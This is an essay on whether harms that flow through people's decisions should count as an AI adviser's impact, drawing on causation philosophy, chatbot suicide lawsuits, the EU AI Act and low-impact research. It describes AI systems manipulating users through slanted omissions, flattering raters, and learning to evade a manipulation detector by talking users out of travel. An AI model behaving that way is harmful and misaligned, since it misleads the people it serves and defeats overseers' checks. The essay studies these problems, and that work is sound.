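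A utilitarian, who judges acts by how much they improve everyone's welfare, would say that Jim should obviously shoot. Williams allowed that shooting might be right, but not that it was obviously right, and he objected to the utilitarian's reasoning. If Jim refuses, twenty people will die. But Williams argued that it is misleading to describe those deaths as something Jim does to the world through Pedro, because this leaves out that Pedro is carrying out his own intentions and projects.

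The flood official has projects too, such as keeping the residents alive and keeping her job. Describing the evacuation as something the adviser did through her also leaves her out. However, Williams didn't deny that the deaths depended on Jim's choice, and this dependence is the only reason to think Jim should shoot. Jim's case shows that an outcome can depend on what someone does without being something that person did. A designer who wants to know how much an answer changes the world only needs to know what depends on that answer.

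Part of Williams's argument doesn't carry over to an oracle. He thought utilitarianism threatened Jim's integrity because it required him to set aside his deepest commitments whenever other people's projects made that the best option. An oracle isn't supposed to have such commitments, so it loses nothing comparable when its designers make it account for readers' reactions.

### The case for counting the effect as the system's

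Someone can count the evacuation as the adviser's effect and still accept that the official chose freely, because the evacuation depended on the adviser's answer and the official's reaction to it was predictable.

The argument is much stronger if the adviser chose among several answers. It could have returned nothing, a hedged answer or a plain one, with a 20%, 30% or 90% chance of an evacuation respectively. She would have decided freely in each case, but only after the adviser had set the odds. A system that can choose among a thousand true answers and predict the reader's response to each can use its choice of answer to select the reader's decision.

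The earlier person usually imposes less risk than the later one, because the harm also requires the later person to act. Bazargan-Forward notes that this isn't always so, and an adviser with many readers is a clear exception. Suppose a system gives the same instructions to 1,000 people, each of whom independently has a 1% chance of using them to injure someone. Each reader imposes only a 1% risk, but it is almost certain that the instructions will be used to injure someone.

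Defenders of the voluntary intervention principle can reply that predicting a choice isn't the same as making it. A waiter who knows that a regular customer always orders the fish doesn't order it for him by bringing the menu. They can also question whether the adviser selected the reaction at all. If the adviser is scored only against the river gauge, it would give the same forecast whether the official was certain to evacuate or certain not to, so her reaction, though predictable, played no part in the choice of answer.

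A useful test is whether the system would have answered differently if it had predicted a different reaction. If so, the predicted reaction helped determine the answer, as Omar's temper helped determine what Stringer told him. If not, the system is more like the forecaster who mentions rain because it will rain. Its answer still changed what happened, and its makers can still be careless, as the worker with the bulldozer was, if they ignored a harmful reaction they could have foreseen.

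### The case for leaving the effect with the person

The opposing argument is strongest when the decision concerns the reader's own life. Suppose a man with cancer asks an AI adviser about a treatment. It tells him, accurately, that the treatment gives him a 30% chance of living two more years and will make him very ill. He understands this, declines the treatment and dies within months. He could have chosen otherwise, and the choice was his to make.

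Feinberg put great weight on that entitlement. *Joel Feinberg and the Justification of Hard Paternalism* quotes his view that a person must be the one to decide what happens to his own life, "for better or worse", where others' interests aren't directly involved. That view is compatible with his claim that one person can cause another's voluntary act. Even if the adviser's answer caused the man to refuse treatment, he may still have had the right to refuse.

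Counting his death against the adviser would also have absurd implications. Doctors and librarians would be doing harm whenever someone used their information to make an informed choice that ended badly, and the safest adviser would be one that told people nothing they might act on.

The other side can reply that attributing an effect to someone doesn't mean blaming them for it. Blomberg holds Stringer to blame because Stringer acted wrongly and out of ill will. A doctor who gives a patient accurate information so that he can decide does neither, even if her answer changes when he dies. So informing people isn't wrong just because it has effects.

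This reply works for blame but not for an impact penalty that counts readers' decisions, because the adviser would lose points for any answer that changed the man's mind. That is a good reason not to penalise every effect that comes through a person's decision, but it doesn't show that the answer had no effect.

The argument from entitlement is also weaker when a reader decides for other people. The flood official's authority comes from her office, and the residents who could drown if she is wrong never agreed to rely on a chatbot. Defenders of the principle can fairly reply that an office exists partly to settle who must account for a decision. If the city treats the evacuation as something the computer did, there may be no one who has to explain it.

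Anyone who argues that the effect is the reader's alone also has to show that she understood what she read. The persuasion experiments suggest that readers may not notice false claims, and even on Hart and Honoré's view, an uninformed choice doesn't break the chain of causation.

### Where informing ends and manipulation begins

If a manipulated choice does not break the causal chain, it matters a great deal what counts as manipulation. The hard cases involve no false statements. Suppose the official asks whether to evacuate, and the adviser returns three facts: eight of the last ten warnings at this level were false alarms, the last evacuation cost £4 million, and two people died in traffic accidents on the way out. The answer leaves out that the river upstream is a metre higher than it was on any of those ten occasions, and the official decides that everyone should stay at home.

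The adviser may have left out the gauge reading because training rewarded short answers. Or training may have rewarded it for preventing evacuations, and it learnt to use these facts with officials who had nearly lost their jobs over a false alarm.

| What makes an influence manipulative | Gauge reading left out for brevity | Gauge reading left out to work on her fear |
|---|---|---|
| It uses false statements | Not manipulative | Not manipulative |
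| It creates a false impression | Manipulative only if intent isn't required | Manipulative |
| It bypasses her reasoning | Not manipulative | Unclear |
| It exploits a weakness | Not manipulative | Manipulative |

An account based on deception must cover more than false statements to apply to either version. The official comes away wrongly believing that tonight resembles the ten earlier nights. But every answer leaves something out, and nearly all of them give somebody a wrong impression, so the account needs a standard for what she should have been told. The standard is fairly easy to state for a flood, because an honest expert would mention the record water level first. It is much harder to say which facts an honest answer about a failing marriage must include.

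Other philosophers focus on whether an influence bypasses a person's reasoning. *On the manipulator-focused response to manipulation cases* describes views on which someone's responsibility is in doubt if her attitudes arose by bypassing her capacities for control over her mental life. Hypnosis is a clear example. The official, however, reasoned quite well from the three facts, though they were poor information to reason from. This account therefore has trouble with selective answers in general. It might apply if fear of another false alarm kept her from thinking at all.

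The same work evaluates *manipulator-focused* views, which place the problem in the other agent's role rather than in what happened inside the person. These views fit human schemers better than AI systems. If manipulation requires an intention and an AI adviser has none, the adviser can't manipulate anyone, even if training has made it choose facts exactly as a schemer would.

An account based on exploited weakness fits the fear version best, and it doesn't require an intention if what training rewarded can stand in for one. It also covers the simulated therapy chatbots that encouraged drug use only in users whose profiles suggested they would welcome it, at least where the cue was gullibility. But it does not cover the version in which the answer left out the gauge reading for brevity, though that answer kills just as many people. The omission is a serious error, and her choice was still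 uninformed, so her choice doesn't break the causal chain whether or not the answer counts as manipulative.

An influence that would fail if disclosed doesn't necessarily undermine a person's choice, because people can object to an influencer's purpose even when they understood everything they needed to know about the choice. Disclosure does distinguish some cases. If someone told the official that the answer omitted a record river level, she would stop trusting it, whereas telling her why the adviser recommended an evacuation would probably strengthen her resolve. But Du Bois-Pedain discusses a criminal case in which a man drank whisky with a false friend who secretly hoped it would kill him. He would presumably have refused the drink if he had known, but he wasn't mistaken about the whisky.

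For Blomberg, it matters less whether Stringer lies or tells the truth. If Stringer invents the murder and frames Mouzone for it, he can foresee Omar's revenge just as well as when he reports a real one, and he is fully to blame in both cases. The lie may reduce Omar's blame, and Murray and Lombrozo found that people do hold manipulated agents less responsible, but it doesn't follow that telling the truth reduces Stringer's blame.

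### No fixed total of responsibility

That last step is easy to get wrong because people often picture responsibility as a pie, a fixed amount to be divided. On that view, Omar bears all of it if he acts freely, and if he bears less because Stringer deceived him, Stringer bears the rest. Blomberg rejects this picture, as Zimmerman did before him. How much each man is to blame depends on what he did, intended and could foresee. If Omar kills with unexpected brutality, for instance, the brutality adds to his blame but not to Stringer's.

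The differences that individual people make to an outcome don't have to add up to the total difference either. Suppose that one night the official will evacuate only if the adviser recommends it, and that nobody else can give the order. With both the recommendation and the order, the expected number of deaths is 20. If either is missing, it is 500. The recommendation therefore saves an expected 480 lives, and so does the order. Both figures are correct, even though they add up to 960, twice the expected number of lives saved.

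Compensation is different because it has a fixed total. If a flood destroys a house worth £300,000, the owner should get £300,000 in total, and a court may have to divide that sum among several parties. Dividing it doesn't show that each party was only partly to blame.

If responsibility is not a fixed total to be divided, a reader can be fully responsible for misusing an answer without excusing whoever supplied it. Bazargan-Forward argues that the later person may even have committed an extra wrong. The vandal who takes the bulldozer wrongs the owner of the damaged property, but he also wrongs the careless worker by making him liable for damage he never wanted. Similarly, a user who poses as a nurse to get information about overdoses, and then poisons her husband, wrongs both him and the people who built the adviser. The wrong done to the builders does not excuse any carelessness they showed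 about such requests.

None of this implies that everyone in a chain is fully to blame. An engineer may bear no blame for a reader's reaction, but that would be because she could not have foreseen it, not because the reader has already taken the blame.

### Impact without moral responsibility

An AI adviser may not be capable of deserving blame. According to Blomberg, a person is responsible for an action if she controls it freely, knows what she is doing and its moral significance, can feel and understand attitudes such as guilt and indignation, and acts on desires that are her own rather than the product of manipulation that bypassed her reasoning. Nobody has shown that a present-day language model feels guilt, and it is at best unclear whether desires installed by training could be its own. A system that fails a condition might still be responsible, since Blomberg allows that some of the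 conditions may be unnecessary.

An AI system can have an impact without being morally responsible for it. Stringer's gun isn't responsible for anything, but Mouzone still dies because it fired. If an AI adviser's forecast leads a thousand officials to keep people in the path of a flood, the forecast has an enormous effect even if the system can't be blamed. A designer who left the resulting deaths out of an impact measure because the system was blameless would be confusing how much the system changed with whether it was at fault.

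The company that built the system can't excuse itself by saying that the system isn't responsible for anything. On Glanville Williams's account, an intervening actor breaks the chain of causation only if he is of sound mind and knows fully what he is doing. The system doesn't meet that description, so it can't break the chain between its makers and the flood. Only a person's free and informed act could do that, and if the forecast was wrong, the officials' decisions to rely on it weren't informed.

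## How courts, regulators, developers and the public assign these effects

Judges hearing claims for damages, officials enforcing a ban on manipulation, and companies choosing which capabilities to test for have to decide how far a person's free choice separates an adviser from the consequences, though philosophers can leave the question open. Ordinary intuitions also matter, because lawyers often treat legal causation as common sense and American juries consist of ordinary people.

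### When an AI tells a person to commit a crime

*Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (Carro and Lagnado, 2026) reports a series of online experiments about a fictional bank theft. In one version, an AI tells a man named Henry Brown to make money by hacking the bank's accounts, and he does so without its help. In another, the AI tells him only to make money quickly, and he thinks of the hacking himself. Other versions swap the roles, so that Henry gives the instruction and the AI does the hacking. Participants rated how much the AI and Henry had each caused the losses, and how much each was to blame, on separate scales from 0 to 100.

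| Instruction | Who hacks the bank | AI as cause | Henry as cause | Blame for AI | Blame for Henry |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI: make money by hacking | Henry | 56 | 84 | 57 | 87 |
| AI: make money | Henry | 27 | 93 | 26 | 94 |
| Henry: make money by hacking | AI | 62 | 82 | 47 | 87 |
| Henry: make money | AI | 80 | 51 | 74 | 50 |

The top two rows come from 160 people in the UK and the US, split about evenly between the versions. The bottom two rows come from an earlier group of about 110 people.

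Participants gave the AI that proposed the crime a causal rating of 56, even though it only produced an instruction and Henry decided to break the law. The causal ratings for Henry and the AI in that row add up to 140, so participants weren't dividing a fixed amount between them.

Carro and Lagnado also asked participants how likely the losses would have been without each contribution. When the AI proposed the hacking, the average answers were 31 without the AI and 29 without Henry. Participants thus thought the theft depended on both about equally, but they still rated Henry much higher as a cause.

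When only Henry or only the AI had chosen the crime, the one that chose it got the higher rating. But Henry scored 93 for thinking of the hacking and doing it, while the AI scored 80 for the same conduct. Carro and Lagnado attribute the difference to people seeing an AI as less autonomous than a human, and so as closer to a tool that passes on someone else's decision.

In another experiment by Carro and Lagnado, a software tool, rather than a person, carries out the AI's directions. Henry asks a language model for money, the model decides on hacking, and the tool does it. The language model scored 69 as a cause, compared with 56 for the AI that directed Henry. This difference is consistent with people seeing an AI as less of a cause when a human carries out its directions. But the stories differ in other ways, and Carro and Lagnado didn't test this comparison.

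All of these ratings concern one made-up crime, and the participants had nothing at stake. The wording may also have affected the comparison between the top two rows, since the story called the AI "rogue" only in the version where it proposed the hacking. For advisers, the more serious limitation is that Henry knew what he was doing and nobody lied to him about the bank. The experiments therefore tested reactions to a free and informed act and don't show how participants would rate an AI that misled an official about a river.

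### Punishing people who followed selfish advice

In *Does AI and Human Advice Mitigate Punishment for Selfish Behavior?*, Leib, Köbis and Soraperra (2025) studied real choices with small sums of money. Sixty people chose between keeping 100 points, worth £4, and keeping 60 points while 40 went to a carbon-offset scheme. Some first read advice written by another person or by GPT-4 that recommended one of the options. A representative sample of 633 Americans then judged these choices. They could spend up to 20 of their own points on punishment, and each point they spent cost the decision-maker three.

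The evaluators spent an average of 5.4 points punishing a selfish choice that someone had made without advice. They spent 4.3 points, about a fifth less, if the person had followed selfish advice, and 6.1 if the person had ignored advice to be generous. The punishment for following selfish advice was about the same whether a human or an AI had written it (4.35 and 4.33 points).

The evaluators also rated responsibility on a scale from 0 (the decision-maker was fully responsible) to 100 (the adviser was fully responsible). When someone had followed selfish advice, the average rating was 37.8 for a human adviser and 35.7 for an AI. The difference is small, and Leib and colleagues treat the result as exploratory.

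Leib and colleagues suggest that the ratings and the punishments differed partly because the scale forced people to divide a fixed amount of responsibility. The evaluators also never read the advice and could not punish the adviser. By contrast, a jury in a lawsuit against an AI company would hear a great deal about what the chatbot wrote and could hold the company liable.

When Carro and Lagnado added a developer to the story, people were quite willing to hold it responsible. In one version, Henry orders the hacking, and the developer knew from testing that its AI could help attack banks but released it anyway to beat competitors. About 80 people gave the developer an average causal rating of 78, compared with 86 for Henry and 54 for the AI that did the hacking. In another version, Henry asks only for money, and the developer has skipped proper security tests. Adding that developer lowered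 Henry's ratings but left the AI's largely unchanged.

### Garcia v. Character Technologies

To win damages for a death in the United States, a family generally has to show that the death would not have happened without the defendant's conduct, and that the two are closely enough connected to make liability fair. Lawyers call these requirements *but-for* and *proximate* causation. American courts have traditionally treated suicide as an intervening act that breaks the connection, with exceptions such as when the defendant had a duty to protect the person or caused the state of mind that led to the death. Foreseeability often decides whether an exception applies.

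Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies in a Florida federal court in October 2024, after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, died by suicide. The company runs Character.AI, where users talk to chatbots that play characters. According to *Character.AI and Google agree to settle lawsuits over teen mental health harms* (Duffy, 2026), the suit alleged that the company had no proper safeguards to stop the boy from forming a relationship with a chatbot that drew him away from his family, and that the service responded inadequately when he expressed thoughts of self-harm. Garcia also sued the founders and Google, which had licensed the company's technology.

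Her lawyers had to address the fact that her son performed the last act himself. Tech Justice Law, which represents her, summarises the complaint as arguing that his death was the "predictable result" of how the defendants designed and marketed the app. A predictable act is harder to present as an independent event that broke the causal link between the company and his death. His age matters too, because Glanville Williams's version of the doctrine of voluntary intervention applies only to people old enough to be responsible for what they do.

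The complaint also alleges that the company did wrong well before any particular message was sent. In *Testimony of Megan Garcia* (2025), given to a US Senate subcommittee, Garcia accused the company of designing its chatbots to seem human, win children's trust and keep them talking. She said one chatbot had falsely claimed to be a licensed psychotherapist. If such a design was careless, the company was at fault before the boy typed anything, much as the construction worker was at fault before the vandal found the keys.

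In May 2025, Judge Anne Conway allowed most of the case to go ahead. MLex's *Character Technologies, Google must face US claims over teen's suicide* (2025) lists wrongful death, negligence and product liability among the surviving claims. Conway dismissed a claim that the company had intentionally inflicted emotional distress and the claims against Google's parent company, Alphabet. At this stage, a judge assumes the claimant's allegations are true and decides whether they would support a claim, so Conway did not decide whether the chatbot caused the death.

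*Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, a post on Eric Goldman's blog, quotes the main passages of Judge Conway's order and criticises most of them. On negligence, Conway wrote that the defendants had "created a foreseeable risk of harm" by releasing the app and were in a position to control that risk. She allowed product liability claims about defects in the app, such as the lack of age checks, but not about the ideas or expressions in it.

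Distinguishing between the app and its ideas would let a court hold a company liable for harm that results from how a reader responds to the app's words, without ruling that the words were defective. Goldman's blog calls the distinction illusory because nobody can discuss the app's defects without discussing what the app does. That objection is fair about causation, since a missing age check could have harmed the boy only through the conversations it let him have. But a court can still have reason to treat the app and its ideas differently, because a company can add an age check without deciding which ideas adults may read.

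The defendants also argued that users have a constitutional right to receive what the chatbots write. Conway was not prepared to treat the output as protected speech at that stage. Brittain (2025), in *Court Says Google, AI Firm Must Face Mother's Lawsuit Over Suicide*, quotes her as saying the companies had failed to explain why "words strung together by an LLM" are speech. If a higher court disagreed, it could reject some claims of this kind on free-speech grounds even where the causal evidence was strong, leaving the user to bear the effect.

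No court will decide who caused this death unless the case reopens. In January 2026, the parties told the court that they had reached a settlement in principle, which also covered the founders and Google. JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026) reported that the court dismissed the case and gave the parties 90 days to finalise the agreement or reopen the case for good cause. The companies also settled four other cases in Colorado, New York and Texas. Reuters' *Google, AI firm settle lawsuit over teen's suicide linked to chatbot* reported that the terms were not immediately available.

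Character.AI declared bankruptcy in October 2026, according to *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy* (Dupré, 2026). The bankruptcy could make claims against Google over its part in the technology more important to families who sue later. Conway had let Garcia argue that Google was liable as a component maker, on the theory that the underlying language model made the app defective.

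### Raine v. OpenAI

The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide in 2025, sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, that August. They allege that ChatGPT was a defective product that encouraged their son's suicidal thinking and that the company failed to warn parents of known dangers.

OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused the death. In *OpenAI blames teen's suicide on his "misuse" of ChatGPT*, Thubron quotes the company's formal answer, in which it attributes the harm "in whole or in part" to misuse, unauthorised use, unforeseeable use and several other kinds of improper use. That sentence combines at least three arguments, and some could succeed while others fail.

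OpenAI argues that other things explain Raine's death. Its filing refers to his mental health and circumstances, and claims he told ChatGPT that he had begun to have suicidal thoughts at 11, years before he used the chatbot. If true, this would show that he was already at risk, but not that ChatGPT made no difference. A court would have to decide what would probably have happened without it.

OpenAI also argues that the boy broke its terms of service, which prohibit asking ChatGPT for advice about self-harm and tell users not to rely on its output as their only source of facts. The family's lawyer, Jay Edelson, replied that OpenAI was faulting him for using ChatGPT "in the very way it was programmed to act". A breach might count against a user, but it doesn't settle whether the company should have done more to protect people who would predictably break the terms.

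Those terms weaken the claim that his use was unforeseeable. Companies don't usually prohibit things they haven't thought of, so the family can cite the prohibition as evidence that OpenAI expected some users to ask. OpenAI might answer that it foresaw the general danger but not what happened in this case. Carro and Lagnado suspected that their participants were thinking of a similarly general danger when they rated the developer as better able than Henry to foresee the hacking.

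The phrase "in whole or in part" allows for a partial defeat. In many American cases, a jury can find several parties at fault and reduce the damages by the share of fault it assigns to the person who was harmed, so OpenAI could be found to be a cause of the death and still pay less. All of these documents are pleadings, which set out what each side intends to prove and are not findings.

### A user's death and a third person's

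In other cases, the ChatGPT user also killed someone else. Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself in August 2025, after conversations in which ChatGPT allegedly confirmed his belief that she was spying on him. His estate sued OpenAI in federal court, and her estate sued in a California state court.

OpenAI asked the federal judge, Richard Seeborg, to throw out the estate's case because of the overlap, but he refused in April 2026. According to Legal Newsline's *OpenAI can't pull plug on family's suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*, he reasoned that whether the model encouraged delusions in a way that caused Adams's death is "not necessarily coextensive" with whether it caused Soelberg's suicide. The same conversations could therefore be a legal cause of one death but not the other.

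Unlike her son, Adams never used the chatbot, so nobody can argue that she misused it or accepted its terms. But her son killed her deliberately, and a deliberate killing is the standard example of an act that breaks a causal chain. Her estate's best answer is probably that he was not of sound mind and acted on false beliefs, so his act was not free and informed enough to break the chain. His own estate can use the same facts, though it has to explain why it should recover damages when he had killed someone. The federal complaint alleges that neither death would have happened "but for" his relationship with ChatGPT, but proving that would not settle whether the connection was close enough for liability.

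The state court later consolidated the Adams case with a dozen others against OpenAI, so judges there may eventually rule on these issues together.

In newer complaints, plaintiffs seem to anticipate OpenAI's argument about other causes. IT-Online's *New lawsuits allege OpenAI negligence* (2026) describes three suits that Tech Justice Law filed in San Francisco. One concerns a 15-year-old who, according to the complaint, had no history of mental health problems before ChatGPT led him into conversations about life as suffering. A police investigation found no family or emotional cause for his death. If those facts are correct, they make it harder to say that he would have died anyway. But they are only indirect evidence about the chatbot, because investigators can miss a cause and many people who die by suicide have no recorded history of mental health problems.

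### What Article 5(1)(a) of the EU AI Act counts

A lawsuit usually begins after someone has been hurt. Article 5(1)(a) of the European Union's AI Act, which has applied since February 2025, instead prohibits a kind of influence. To fall under it, a system has to meet several conditions together:

- It uses subliminal techniques, or purposefully manipulative or deceptive ones.
- The aim or the effect is to distort someone's behaviour materially, by appreciably impairing her ability to make an informed decision.
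- She takes a decision that she would not otherwise have taken.
- The decision causes significant harm to her or to others, or is reasonably likely to.

The person's decision is an element of the offence, so there is no breach of the Article without one. Under the doctrine of voluntary intervention, a later decision can excuse whoever acted earlier. The two rules conflict little, however, because the Article covers only decisions that were not properly informed, and such decisions never broke the chain of causation under the doctrine.

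The third condition depends on what would have happened otherwise, so an average effect across many users would not show that a particular person's decision meets it. The fourth condition is easier to meet because reasonably likely harm counts even if luck prevents it.

If training had taught the adviser to play on the official's fear of another false alarm, its answer, which left out the river's record height, could well be prohibited. If the adviser left the height out only to be brief, the omission impaired her ability to decide just as badly, but it is hard to call that a manipulative technique. The Article therefore does not cover most honest errors, even those that kill many people.

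Under the Act's recitals, which explain its provisions, the provider need not have intended the harm, despite the word "purposefully". The recitals also exclude distortions that result from outside factors the provider could not reasonably foresee or control. The European Commission's February 2025 guidelines go further and accept that a system can learn manipulative techniques from its training data, or because they earn better human ratings. That would cover something like the simulated therapy chatbots, which learned to encourage gullible users though nobody asked them to. The guidelines don't bind courts, so a judge could still read "purposefully" more strictly, as requiring someone who intended to manipulate.

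Ordinary persuasion remains legal. If an AI adviser uses accurate river data to persuade an official to evacuate, the Article doesn't apply, even if this completely changes her decision, because the adviser has improved her ability to make an informed decision.

### The EU's code for general-purpose models

Companies can voluntarily use the EU's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, published in July 2025, to show that they comply with parts of the AI Act. Its safety and security chapter covers only the most capable models, those that the Act classes as posing systemic risk. Every signatory to the chapter must assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and *harmful manipulation*.

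The code defines this as using persuasion, deception or personalised targeting to strategically distort the behaviour or beliefs of large populations or of people who make high-stakes decisions. It gives particular weight to long conversations and to influence that people can't reasonably detect. A single flood official would arguably qualify as a high-stakes decision-maker.

The code concerns what a model would make possible, so nobody has to show that a particular answer changed a particular decision. A company has to test the model, estimate the risk and set, in advance, measurable capability levels that determine whether the risk is acceptable. It could use evidence like the persuasion experiments, though a ten-point shift in a survey doesn't translate easily into a level of risk.

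The code is broader than Article 5(1)(a) in one respect because it lists persuasion alongside deception, and persuasion can work entirely through true statements. How much broader it is depends on what "distortion" means. If a model gives a million voters accurate reasons to change their minds, calling the result a distortion implies that something was wrong with the influence, but the definition doesn't explain what.

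### Developers' thresholds

OpenAI once had a threshold for persuasion of any kind. Its *Preparedness Framework*, first published in December 2023, rated models from low to critical on persuasion, cyberattacks, weapons and model autonomy. A model was rated critical for persuasion if it could convince almost anyone to act on a belief that went against their natural interest. OpenAI committed not to release a model that still rated high in any category after safeguards. In August 2024, it rated GPT-4o's written persuasion just inside the medium level.

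In April 2025, OpenAI removed persuasion from the tracked categories, saying that the framework now covers only risks of severe harm and that persuasion doesn't meet the criteria. Severe harm means the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. A tracked risk must also be plausible, measurable, new compared with what people could already do, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. OpenAI added that many of the problems persuasion poses need society-wide solutions, and that it would address others through its usage rules, its work against influence operations and continued research.

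The argument is reasonable for a single conversation. The flood decision changes the expected number of deaths by 480, well below the thousands that OpenAI's definition requires, and the deaths of individual teenagers fall far below that threshold. But a model with hundreds of millions of users could cause severe harm through many small effects, none of which would look severe in a test of one conversation. A requirement that harm be immediate also tends to exclude slow effects spread over many people, unless the damage can't be undone.

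A risk that leaves the framework can still be tested. In October 2025, OpenAI announced that it would add emotional reliance on ChatGPT to its standard safety tests for future models. But a bad result in those tests doesn't automatically stop a release the way a high persuasion rating would have under the 2023 framework.

In September 2025, Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its *Frontier Safety Framework* as a *critical capability level*, a point at which a model could cause severe harm without extra safeguards. A model reaches this level if someone could misuse it to change beliefs and behaviour systematically and substantially in identified high-stakes settings, and this could reasonably be expected to cause additional harm on a severe scale. The company said the addition put into practice its earlier research on how generative AI manipulates people.

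The two companies disagree less than this suggests, because both restrict their frameworks to severe harm and neither would count a single suicide or bad evacuation. They differ over whether influence through conversation can plausibly cause harm on that scale and whether anyone can usefully measure it in advance. DeepMind's definition also refers to misuse, which fits a propagandist directing a model but fits less well when a chatbot has learned to flatter lonely people because they rate it highly.

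### One influence under different rules

The table uses invented cases to show the differences. "Possible" means that the case could qualify, depending on further facts.

| What happens | Negligence suit | Article 5(1)(a) | EU code | OpenAI's 2025 thresholds | DeepMind's 2025 threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A careless forecast leads one official to keep a city in place, and 480 more people die | Possible | No | Unlikely | No | No |
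| A chatbot plays on a lonely man's fears until he gives away his savings | Possible | Possible | Only as evidence of a wider capability | No | Only as evidence of a wider capability |
| A model changes an election with accurate arguments | Unlikely | No | Possible | No | Only if severe harm is likely |

None of these approaches automatically rules out an AI system's role in a harm because a person decided to act. Participants in Carro and Lagnado's experiment gave the AI a substantial causal rating even though Henry chose to commit a crime. Conway let a case proceed even though it centered on a boy's own act. The EU code and DeepMind's threshold both count harm that models could cause through people's beliefs.

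Courts, regulators and developers treat carelessness differently. A court can hold a company liable for a negligent forecast, while the EU ban and DeepMind's threshold require some kind of manipulation. The public's view of careless advice is harder to infer, because the advisers in both experiments recommended something selfish or illegal.

Courts, regulators and developers also use different thresholds of harm. One death is enough for a lawsuit and one significant harm is enough for Article 5(1)(a), but the thresholds in developers' frameworks begin at disasters. A company can therefore correctly place its model below every threshold in its own framework and still lose in court.

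OpenAI's own framework also does not match the EU code it signed. The code requires measurable levels for harmful manipulation, but three months before signing, OpenAI had removed persuasion from the framework in which it set its own levels.

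## Ways of weighing effects that pass through people

Courts and regulators can judge an adviser's effects case by case, often after someone has come to harm. A designer who wants a low-impact system has to decide in advance which effects will count against it, because counting all of them penalises good advice and counting none permits terrible advice.

### Wanted and unwanted reactions

In Arbital's *Low impact*, the AI alignment researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky imagines telling an AI to paint all cars pink while changing as little else as possible. People will notice that their cars are pink, and some will gasp. If the penalty counts these reactions, the AI has a reason to prevent them, perhaps by obscuring people's vision. An AI that cures cancer under the same kind of penalty might kill enough people to keep the death rate where it was.

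Yudkowsky objects that exempting everything that follows from completing the task would allow too much. The AI might use paint made of tiny self-replicating machines, and their spread across the countryside would also follow from the cars being pink. People would accept the gasps at the pink cars but not the spread of the machines, and that distinction depends on a judgement about which consequences are good. Low impact was attractive because it seemed to avoid such judgements.

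He considers one way to draw the line without them, which is to penalize only consequences that are unusual for the completed task. Most ways of painting a car pink lead its owner to notice, while very few release replicating machines. As a counterexample, he offers an AI that shuts down a nuclear plant. It should err on the side of releasing no radioactivity, rather than aim for the amount that a typical shutdown releases.

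Flood warnings have a similar problem. If accurate warnings usually lead officials to evacuate people, the evacuation is a normal consequence and the penalty doesn't apply to it. But if officials usually ignore warnings, a warning clear enough to make them act is unusual, and the system is penalized for the lives the warning saves.

### Asking people which changes matter

In the discussion under *Low impact*, Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, proposed that the agent learn to predict which changes a person would call problematic if asked, and avoid them. Designers would only need to give the agent enough information to predict the person's judgements, rather than list every forbidden change.

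Christiano argued that this should work at least as well as teaching the agent a measure of impact. Suppose the agent can learn which changes are big but not which are important, and 1% of big changes are important. It can then assign every big change a 1% chance of being important, and a cautious agent would avoid or flag them all. Anything else it learns about importance can only improve its predictions.

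Yudkowsky replied partly that people can check only a limited number of items. Ten checkers who each do four careful checks and forty quick ones a day can cover 440 items. If the agent ranks a catastrophic change as only the thousandth most suspicious, nobody looks at it. An adviser would exceed the checkers' capacity much sooner. If it answered a million questions a day, they could check fewer than one answer in 2,000.

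He also doubted that an agent would extend people's verdicts to new situations as they would wish. The right pattern of static can fool an image classifier, and an agent that searches hard for plans it predicts people will accept may find ones that fool its predictions in the same way. Christiano thought defining low impact by hand was worse, because learning had a better record than hand-designed solutions and low impact didn't look likely to have a clean definition. Both views have had some support since. Hand-written penalties have mostly stayed in small test worlds, while companies train chatbots on human judgements at enormous scale. Some of those chatbots have learnt to flatter the people who judge them.

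The verdict an agent predicts is less reliable for advice than for painting cars, because advice works by changing the mind of the person who gives the verdict. An official who keeps everyone at home because of a misleading answer may say afterwards that she was happy with the answer. A useful verdict would have to come from her before she reads the answer, or from someone who knows what the answer left out.

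### Five rules and three answers

Suppose the flood official could get one of three answers. If she gets no answer, she evacuates the city with probability 0.2, and the expected number of deaths is 404.

- A plain, accurate "evacuate" raises the probability to 0.9 and cuts expected deaths to 68.
- A false "the river will stay low" reduces the probability to 0.05, for 476 expected deaths.
- A slanted answer lists true facts about past false alarms and omits tonight's record river level. It reduces the probability to 0.1, for 452 expected deaths.

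The table shows how much influence over that probability would count against the system under each of five rules. Under the last rule, the acceptable answers are the plain one and one that is accurate but hedged. If the system gives the hedged answer, she evacuates with probability 0.3.

| What the rule counts | Accurate | False | True but slanted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every effect | 0.7 | 0.15 | 0.1 |
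| No effect | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Effects of manipulation | 0 | 0 for an honest error, 0.15 for a deception | 0 or 0.1, depending on the account of manipulation |
| Effects she would not endorse if fully informed | 0 | 0.15 | 0.1 |
| How far the system could steer her by choosing among acceptable answers | 0.6 | 0.6, or 0.85 if the false answer passes as acceptable | 0.6, or 0.8 if the slanted answer passes as acceptable |

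Counting every effect gives by far the highest, and therefore worst, score to the only answer that saves anyone. The bad answers score much lower because she was unlikely to evacuate anyway.

Counting none of the effects that pass through people has the same result as exempting the message from the penalty. The system has no reason to hedge, but the rule treats an answer that saves 336 people the same as one that kills 72.

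Counting only manipulation avoids penalising the accurate answer, which is correct, but it also leaves out the 72 extra deaths if the system simply misread the gauge. For the slanted answer, the score depends on whether manipulation requires an intention, which philosophers dispute. If designers put a manipulation detector into the reward, training will favour whatever influence the detector misses. Something like this happened when Williams and colleagues screened out lies about travel bookings and their model learnt to talk users out of travelling.

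The rule about informed endorsement handles these three answers best, since it counts both harmful ones and exempts the good one. But the user's endorsement may do little to protect other people. A landlord who asks how to frighten a tenant into leaving will fully endorse an effective answer, and he may like it more if he is better informed.

"Fully informed" must also be limited to what someone could have known at the time. If it included knowing how the night turned out, the official would reject an honest 60% warning whenever the flood didn't arrive.

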